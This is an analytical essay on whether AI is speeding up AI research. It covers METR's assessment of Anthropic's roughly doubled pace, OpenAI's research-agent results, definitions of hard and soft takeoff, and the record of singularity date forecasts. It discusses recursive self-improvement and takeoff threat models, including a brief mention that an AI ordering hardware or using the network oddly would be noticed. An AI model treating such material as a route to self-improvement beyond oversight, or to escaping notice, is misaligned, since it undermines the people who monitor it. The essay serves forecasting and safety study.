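Until late 2026, most of the public evidence about whether AI was already speeding up AI research came from surveys of researchers or counts of their output. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no. METR added that the report left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

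Counts of code are more objective but no easier to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this means each researcher's effective output has more than doubled, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. For example, if research depends equally on code and on everything else, and everything else stays the same, eight times the code produces about 2.8 (√8) times the research. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. An AI that writes ten lines where a person would have written five raises the count without adding to the research.

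### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the models themselves. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

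The data covered unreleased models and included the date each became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before the public sees it. METR did not ask for or get access to the unreleased models, so it used Anthropic's records of their performance.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score designed by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before.

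The interval understates the estimate's uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The past trend may also be a poor baseline, because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025.

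After considering all the evidence it had seen, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those whose results a computer can grade. The team said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising either. I think that is a fair reading of the benchmark evidence, which makes some acceleration likely but leaves its size very uncertain.

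Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with the same rate of progress before and after. Adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible.

Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Its private report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Anthropic has promised to treat a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from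 Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could list but not describe what it had seen, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

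The redactions make some conclusions much harder to check than others. Readers can follow how METR got from benchmark scores to 1.9, but they have much less information for judging METR's report that it found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That claim matters most in the dispute over computing power. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

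There are reasons to trust that judgment. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

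### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A company can improve its models faster without a feedback loop, by spending more, hiring better people or having a run of good ideas. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

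If AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase in the rate of progress from 1 to 1.9, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of this estimate.

Tadepalli thinks that AI's share is below half. Ruling out training compute still leaves the computing power used for experiments as a possible cause. If AI makes researchers much more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them correspondingly more chips. In Greenblatt's equation, when labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55 percent of the gain, measured in doublings. Applying that fraction to METR's 80 percent would put AI labour's share at about 44 percent.

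This is partly a disagreement about what counts as a cause, since on Tadepalli's account the company added the chips because AI had made them more useful. But it matters for the next few years because once a company has moved all its chips from other work to research, it has to buy more. An acceleration that depends on adding chips will therefore be harder to repeat than one that comes from better software alone.

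Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to how much AI must be helping each researcher. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation has four steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If they used to account for half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast. She uses a range of two to three.
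2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and experiments have not increased, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.
4. After several months of this, she estimates that AI has to be making researchers about ten times as productive.

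In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure, saying on average that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the agreement with Cotra's estimate may be a coincidence. Her second step assumes that experiments have not increased beyond their old trend. With Greenblatt's exponents, a threefold gain in algorithms requires about 7.4 times the labour if research compute stays on trend, but only three times if research compute has also tripled.

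Whichever figure is right, AI helps individual researchers more than it speeds up the whole company's progress, which fits the objection about computing power. If employees are around ten times as productive but models are improving only twice as fast, something other than labour already limits progress substantially. This limit has not stopped the acceleration, but each further doubling of the pace may need a much larger increase in labour than the last.

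### What AI agents can do in the laboratory

METR was told that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So the speed-up so far comes mainly from AI helping people. How much more AI can speed up research depends on which parts of the work still need people.

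OpenAI has published two reports on this under the same main title. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The company expected its overall progress to lag behind its measures of code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

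The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November. OpenAI found that its agents now complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, as Udinmwen (2026) describes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

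These differences limit the overall gain. Suppose that a project is half monitoring and half coding, that agents instantly finish the tasks they can do, and that people do the rest at their usual speed. People still have to do 21 percent of the monitoring and 75 percent of the coding, or 48 percent of the whole, so the project is about twice as fast. If agents could do all the monitoring, it would be only about 2.7 times as fast as without agents. If they instead raised their success rate in coding from 25 to 79 percent, matching their current rate in monitoring, it would be almost five times as fast.

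METR found a similar unevenness when it tested public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. In the original version, that length doubled every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgment.

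In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is harder to train for than programming or mathematics, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

These results matter for r because estimates of r assume that AI can replace all research labour. If people still have to choose the directions, their judgment becomes the scarce input, and extra agents add less and less. But designing a useful evaluation may be a task that models fail at for several generations and then learn quickly, as they did with programming, so the failures of late 2026 don't show that the limit will last.

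### Why a doubled pace is not yet an explosion

Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement includes processes that only multiply the speed of progress by some factor and processes whose gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's situation could therefore count as recursive self-improvement without leading to an intelligence explosion, which requires the pace of progress to keep rising. A year of data is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

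In the table, one point is the progress a company used to make in a month. In every column, the company makes 24 points in the first year, twice the old amount. In the first column, it has a single breakthrough worth 12 points in the sixth month and otherwise continues at the old pace. In the second, its pace doubles at the start and stays there. In the third, its pace starts at the old level and rises by about 11 percent a month.

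| Months | One breakthrough | Pace doubles once | Pace keeps rising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 21 | 18 | 15 |
| 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 18 | 30 | 36 | 53 |
| 24 | 36 | 48 | 108 |

During the first year, the columns never differ by more than ten points, and from the ninth month on they differ by six or less. With only a handful of models to measure and an uncertain score for each, an evaluator could easily mistake one case for another. Over the next six months, the company would make 6, 12 or 29 points of progress, depending on the case. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, whereas the other two cases would give people much longer.

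The middle case is less stable than it looks because, as she points out, the easier ideas run out. If AI had made researchers ten times as productive in a single step and then stopped improving, the pace of progress would have jumped and gradually fallen back. For the pace to stay doubled, AI's help must keep growing. But that help might grow just enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the research, and progress would then stay fast without accelerating.

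The simplest further measurement is to repeat METR's in 2027, using the dates models become available inside the company. The loop is probably compounding if scores rise faster in the second year than in the first while spending on chips grows no faster than before. If scores keep rising at the same doubled pace, it isn't compounding yet.

A more direct measurement would not require waiting a year. It would compare how much more useful research a company can do with the same chips after each doubling of software efficiency with how much more research the next doubling requires. If the company can do 1.6 times as much research and the next doubling requires 1.4 times as much, that doubling takes about 12 percent less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If the company can do only 1.2 times as much, the next doubling takes 17 percent longer.

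A company could estimate the first figure by giving similar teams the same chips but different generations of AI, and comparing the efficiency gains they find over several months. To estimate the second, it would need records of how much labour and computing power its past improvements took. Anthropic has at least some of the relevant data. The evidence that METR saw but could not publish included Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks.

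## Hard takeoff and soft takeoff

Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. If AI research does start to speed itself up, this transition could take hours or decades. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines a hard takeoff as one lasting minutes, days or months, and a soft takeoff as one lasting years or decades. Other writers divide the two at a different duration, and some measure a different transition.

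### Where the line falls

Eden and colleagues cite Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter, *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, as an example of a hard takeoff that lasts a few hours, but the chapter never uses the term. It would count even a century-long climb to 1,000 times the human level as an explosion of sorts. *Semihard Takeoff* (Goertzel, 2014) describes a hard takeoff as a special case of an intelligence explosion, one that might take five minutes. Goertzel thought this unlikely because people would notice if an AI system ordered a lot of hardware or used the network in strange ways. He expected a "semihard" takeoff of a few years, during which governments and companies would help the AI along because they found it useful.

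Bostrom, as summarised by the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes fast takeoffs (minutes to days), moderate ones (months or years) and slow ones (decades or centuries). A three-year takeoff is therefore soft by LessWrong's definition, moderate by Bostrom's and semihard by Goertzel's.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff by economic growth, so that no one has to measure intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, close to the 20 percent that Nordhaus chose as the threshold for an economic singularity.

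In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years. This period ends at roughly the point where takeoff begins under Bostrom's definition.

| Author | Start and end | Categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
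| Loosemore and Goertzel | From AI that can do AI research to 100–1,000 times human intelligence | An explosion at any speed, even over a century |
| Goertzel | From slightly below the human level to far above it | Hard: about five minutes. Semihard: a few years |
| Bostrom | From human-level AI to superintelligence | Fast: minutes to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or centuries |
| LessWrong | From roughly human-level AI to superintelligence | Hard: minutes to months. Soft: years or decades |
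| Christiano | From ordinary economic growth to a one-year doubling of world output | Slow if a complete four-year doubling comes first |
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | From AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them | Median of about three years |

### Loosemore and Goertzel's replies to seven limits

Loosemore and Goertzel measure takeoff from the moment an AI capable of understanding its own design "turns up for work" at an AI laboratory. They set aside whether and when anyone will build one, and leave open how fast its intelligence would grow. Society would have time to adapt if the first such system took five years to double its intelligence, but very little if it took two months. At a constant doubling time, the system would reach 1,000 times the human level in about 50 years in the first case and 20 months in the second.

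Loosemore and Goertzel argue that none of seven possible limits listed by Sandberg would prevent an intelligence explosion. Two of the limits, slow growth and a lack of investment, are economic. Loosemore and Goertzel answer that a working human-level AI would attract money whatever the state of the economy, because governments would race to develop it and the software and finance industries would want it immediately. Hardly anyone was funding such research when they wrote. They were right that this would change, but the investment came before human-level AI.

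The third limit is the slowness of experiments. However fast an AI thinks, it may have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that a cleverer experimenter might get the same information from a smaller, quicker test. They add that laboratories complain about the cost and scarcity of good researchers, not about how long physical processes take. It would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits set by researchers and by the speed of experiments at the same time.

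That is a good reason to think more researchers would have helped in 2012, but it gives little reason to think a thousand times as much thinking would make research a thousand times as fast, because the second limit could become the main constraint long before then. AI seems to have recently sped up Anthropic's researchers far more than it has sped up the progress of the company's models, which suggests this may happen.

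The fourth limit is that an AI's own software might be too complicated for it to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that the AI could instead run the same software on hardware a thousand times faster. But the clock speeds of ordinary processors have risen little since the mid-2000s, and new kinds of chips need factories and slow physical tests, so the third limit still applies.

Loosemore and Goertzel take the fifth limit, hardware, more seriously. If the first system needs a world-class supercomputer, people could perhaps build hundreds of such machines, but probably not a million within a couple of years. That would limit copying, which is one of the AI's main advantages. But they think a shortage of machines would only slow the early stages. Developments since then have favoured their view, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company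 that has just finished training can run many copies.

The last two limits concern communication, within one AI or between several. If every part of an AI's working memory had to connect to every other part, ten times the memory would need about a hundred times the connections. Signals also can't travel faster than light. Loosemore and Goertzel answer that nerve cells exchange signals only about once a millisecond, so a machine with a similar design could run much faster before either limit mattered. In an online version of the essay, Loosemore (2011) also considers whether intelligence might require a quantum computer, and concludes that this requirement would only delay the explosion until engineers built one.

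The chapter warns against firm conclusions, since some tiny factor that nobody anticipated might set the pace. Yet it ends by saying that the step from human-level AI to an explosion should not be in serious doubt. The warning is better supported than this conclusion, because showing that each limit might be far away doesn't show that all of them are, and one nearby limit would be enough to turn the explosion into ordinary growth.

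In a comment printed with the chapter, the futurist Peter Bishop complains that Loosemore and Goertzel never say how fast an explosion has to be. He also questions their one prerequisite, because people might create an AI without understanding how it works, and the AI might not understand itself either. Engineers have since built neural networks that they only partly understand. This helps the case for an explosion as much as it hurts it, because engineers keep improving those networks anyway, and an AI might do the same.

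### Effort divided by difficulty

Thorstad's dispute with Bostrom turned on a ratio that also sorts out much of the disagreement about speed. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Suppose people supply 10 units of effort a year and each point of intelligence takes 2 units. The system gains 5 points a year. Then AI takes over the research and total effort rises to 100 units a year. If a point still takes 2 units, the system gains 50 points a year. If the easy improvements have run out and a point now takes 20 units, it gains 5, as before. If the AI finds a shortcut and a point needs only 1 unit, it gains 100.

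If effort then rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, growth outpaces an exponential only if recalcitrance falls.

Both sides can accept this equation, because it is little more than a statement that progress depends on effort and difficulty. They disagree about what happens near the human level. Those who expect a hard takeoff think effort will jump there while recalcitrance stays low. Those who expect a soft takeoff think AI's share of the effort will rise over many years, so most of the increase will have happened before AI reaches that level.

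### Hanson's toolmakers

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks an investor to fund its plan to develop tools that help its staff make better tools, keep the best ones for itself, and eventually outgrow much of the world economy. Hanson would advise the investor to be sceptical, because sets of tools that improve one another are common but the gains usually run out quickly. He counts at most three cases in human history in which such tools changed the growth rate of the world economy.

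He then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would make his own team better at building tools. The team was years ahead of its time, but it never pulled away from the rest of the industry. Other people copied its ideas and combined them with their own.

Hanson also thinks that intelligence consists of many useful methods and pieces of knowledge, and that no single insight would put one project far ahead. If so, each project gains more by trading with the others than by working alone, and they all advance together. He was still sceptical of a hard takeoff eight years later, when he explained his reasons to Open Philanthropy in *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016).

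Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools gave his team better screens and keyboards but left their brains, the most important part of the process, unchanged. An AI that improved its own way of thinking would be improving the part that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky later framed the issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability a mind gains when it uses its present ability to improve itself. No company has been able to improve human brains this way, so on his view Hanson's record of past toolmakers is weak evidence about self-improving AI.

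His favourite evidence is the difference between people and chimpanzees. The genetic difference is small, but only people have built cities and reactors, so a modest change in a mind's design can apparently produce an enormous change in what it can do. He also points to overhangs, which are stocks of unused resources. If the world already has plenty of computers when someone finds a much better algorithm, the AI can use them without waiting for more to be built.

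### Christiano's weaker systems

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gives a more general reason to expect a soft takeoff. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so someone will build it first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world. He expects AI that makes the economy grow by, say, 50 percent a year to arrive before any AI that can make it grow by 100 percent, probably years before.

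He explains the chimpanzees differently. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so they were much worse at it than an animal with a brain that size could have been. Companies do try to make AI useful at every stage of its development, so they are unlikely to miss such a large improvement until the end.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this at length in 2021. Yudkowsky agreed that weaker versions of a powerful AI come first but denied that they have to be nearly as useful. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, there was a pile of uranium and graphite that almost could, but it did nothing useful. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before their powered aeroplane, but these were not working aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower.

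Whether AI resembles these inventions depends on whether it must reach some threshold of ability before it is useful. An aeroplane with nine-tenths of the necessary lift cannot fly, but a programmer who can do nine-tenths of a job still saves a colleague a lot of work. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

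His economic test has a weakness that doesn't depend on thresholds. As *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, AI could improve gradually and have little effect on total output until shortly before it dominates the economy. Suppose that AI produces 2 percent of world output and that its output grows tenfold every year, while all other output grows by 3 percent. Total output rises by about 21 percent in the first year and by about 150 percent in the second. It more than doubles in one year without first doubling over four years, so the takeoff is fast by the test, even though AI's growth rate is constant.

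### Three years of progress in one

Most of these arguments predate systems that could do any AI research. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to quantify an explosion that starts when AI can do all AI research. They put the chance at about 60 percent that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and at about 20 percent that it would fit in more than ten years of progress. These estimates imply about a 40 percent chance of between three and ten years of progress, and about a 40 percent chance of a smaller effect or none.

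These figures count years of progress at the recent rate, which came from both better software and more computing power. In the model, all progress comes from software. If the two had contributed equally in the past, making three years of progress in one year would require software to improve six times as fast as before, and making ten years of progress would require it to improve twenty times as fast. Any growth in the supply of chips would add further progress.

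The result depends on four quantities. The first is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. The second is r, the returns to research, which determines whether the pace then rises or falls. The third is how far software can improve before reaching its limits, and the fourth is how much duplicated work slows research when many researchers work in parallel. Davidson and Houlden draw values for these at random from ranges they find plausible, run the model many times and count the outcomes.

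The size of the explosion depends heavily on how far away the limits are. Davidson and Houlden quote Greenblatt's estimate of what a million-fold gain in software would mean. A company might start with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. It would end with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would also surpass a top expert by about three times the gap between a top expert and a typical one. The increases in number and speed account for a factor of 4,000, and the greater ability accounts for the remaining factor of 250.

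Nobody has measured where the limits are. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how much more efficient than the brain software could become, and had others review the answers. When commenters objected that the range was too narrow, Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider and that the model should give more weight to very dramatic explosions. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. By their own reasoning, its 20 percent is therefore probably too low. The 60 percent still depends on estimates of r that could be above or below 1.

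The result also doesn't fit neatly under "hard" or "soft" takeoff. Three years of progress in one year would be startling, but nobody knows whether it would be enough to reach superintelligence.

### One year in *AI 2027*

The best-known takeoff forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and about a year later reaches superintelligence, meaning it is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. An industrial explosion follows in 2028, as robots build more robots.

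The group's takeoff forecast estimates the intervals between milestones, from automated coding to fully automated research and then to superintelligence. The scenario doesn't follow the forecast exactly. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland explained that the group finished the forecast late and made few changes to the scenario, because rewriting it with a takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have been a lot of work. The one-year takeoff is thus a considered guess informed by the forecast rather than a calculated result. The group published a substantially revised model of both timelines and takeoff in December 2025.

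### What 2025 and 2026 looked like

Christiano's central prediction has held up well. AI systems that can't do research alone have become useful enough to speed it up, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that they have sped it up substantially. The leading systems have also come from large companies that spend enormous sums competing with one another. Hanson expected this, and so did Loosemore and Goertzel, who ruled out a lone inventor.

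Hanson's view of intelligence has held up less well. He expected intelligence to require many separate parts, but one general training method has produced many abilities at once. Yudkowsky can fairly count this in his favour.

The economy also looks more as Yudkowsky expected. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes a gradualist picture in which output has already been growing at a wild rate for several years by the time general AI arrives. Output hasn't grown that way so far. Suppose superintelligence arrived at the start of 2029 and doubled world output within a year. For the takeoff to count as slow by Christiano's test, output would have to double between the start of 2025 and the start of 2029. After two years of growth at about 3 percent, it would need to grow by about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028. So if superintelligence comes soon and transforms the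 economy at once, the takeoff will almost certainly be fast by his test, however gradual the technical progress was.

*AI 2027* predicted that in early 2026 AI would be making software progress about 1.5 times as fast. METR's figures imply that by October AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. The measures differ, but they suggest a similar pace. This supports the scenario's account of the period before AI research is automated, but not the explosion it predicts next, because people who expect a soft takeoff also expect that period to look like this. Nothing has yet tested the claim that progress will leap once AI does the research without people.

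### Speed and date

How long a takeoff lasts and when it begins are separate questions. Someone can expect superintelligence in 2090 after a two-week takeoff, or think that a thirty-year takeoff is already under way. The term "slow takeoff" blurs the distinction because people hear it as a claim that powerful AI is far off. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* makes this objection and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

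A smooth takeoff can bring superintelligence sooner than an abrupt one. Suppose superintelligence requires forty years of research at the present pace. If AI gives no help for thirty years and then does the remaining ten years' work in a month, superintelligence arrives after about thirty years. If weaker AI instead doubles the pace of research after ten years and doubles it again after fifteen, people and AI finish half the work by year fifteen and the rest in five more years, so superintelligence arrives after twenty.

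A singularity is also harder to date in a soft takeoff than in a hard one. Marta, the engineer who expects a transition of two decades, might see AI do a fifth of all cognitive work in 2060, do nearly all of it in 2072, and double the world's output in the single year 2080. She could reasonably pick any of these years as the date of the singularity, or decline to pick one. In a hard takeoff all three milestones would fall within a few months, so historians could easily name the year.

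Before the event, however, Marta's view would be more useful for predicting when superintelligence will arrive. If a takeoff must last at least ten years and hasn't begun, superintelligence can't arrive within the next ten. Someone who thinks a takeoff might last only a month can't rule out those years just because a takeoff hasn't begun. They could be as confident as Marta that a singularity will come but have much less idea when.

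Warning is also more useful at some times than at others. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* considers the argument that a year during takeoff is more useful than a year before it, because researchers could test safety methods on very powerful systems and governments would know what they were regulating. The post notes that this benefit has to outweigh the harm of AGI arriving earlier. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company has only a few months to spare and can't be confident that its safety measures have worked. Lifland said that he and his co-authors tried to write an ending in which people took longer, but couldn't find a realistic one.

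A hard takeoff could still come with warning, even if Yudkowsky's reactor is the right comparison. If each neutron in a reactor leads on average to 0.9 others, one neutron produces a total of 10, counting itself. At 0.99 the total is 100, and at 1 it has no limit. Enrico Fermi's team, who built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, measured the neutrons as they added layers and worked out in advance how many layers they would need, though someone watching only for useful power would have seen no sign of what was coming. For AI, the equivalent of counting neutrons would be to measure whether each gain in software speeds up research by more than it makes the next gain harder.

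## Why the date is hard to fix, and what can be said without one

Unlike Fermi's team, forecasters of a singularity don't agree on the threshold, and until recently they had little to measure. Many of their dates have passed without a singularity, and others have moved by decades. Someone who names no year avoids these failures, but has to explain what evidence could prove them wrong.

### The record of dated predictions

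In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and four years of his range remain. Other forecasts have already proved wrong. A chapter in the collection edited by Eden and colleagues lists Good's forecast of 2000 and Yudkowsky's forecast of 2021, which he made as a teenager in 1996.

Several forecasters have predicted when human-level AI will arrive by comparing the speed of computers with that of the brain. Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each arrived at the late 2020s. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, calls the method's record surprisingly good, because these old forecasts probably hold up better than what most people expected at the time. That seems right for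 Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts, but the same method gave Moravec two dates thirty years apart. Davidson's more elaborate model, built on this approach, first gave 2040, but with newer data on computing power and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in a 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. More than a third of the forecasters placed it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. That distance is convenient because it is near enough to interest readers but too far away for anyone to expect much yet. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. Their study is therefore a reason to distrust a forecast of "about twenty years",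 but it does not show that experts know nothing.

AI Impacts has also surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. In 2022 their combined answers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, about a year later, that date had moved 13 years closer, to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for every task. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the gap should not be that large. Answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of AI by a given year or the year that matched a given probability. The results are a useful record of what researchers expected before today's systems existed, but they are poor evidence for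 any particular date because the wording of a question could affect the answers more than anything the researchers knew about AI.

### One group's forecasts

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts in public and gives reasons, so readers can follow how its dates have moved. Its best-known date comes from *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2027. They chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, not as a median forecast, the date by which they thought the chance of AGI would reach 50 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published to announce the scenario, gave 2028 as the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Other members of the team had later medians.

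The most likely year and the median year can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 16 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50 percent. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that several newspapers had compared the AI Futures Project's old most likely year with its new median, which made the group seem to have changed its mind more than it had.

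The table tracks the medians of Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario with him. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

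| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Discussion with Greenblatt (Kokotajlo); corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario (Kokotajlo); a new model (Lifland) |
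| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | First forecasts for this milestone |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in programming than expected |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods of forecasting |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

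In the winter of 2025–26, the forecasters moved their dates later and said that changes to their model had mattered more than anything they had observed in the world. They now assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the programming, which moved their median date for full coding automation three to five years later.

Events mattered more in April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that AI systems were completing ever longer programming tasks. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered his threshold for an Automated Coder from handling tasks that take a person three years to handling tasks that take one year.

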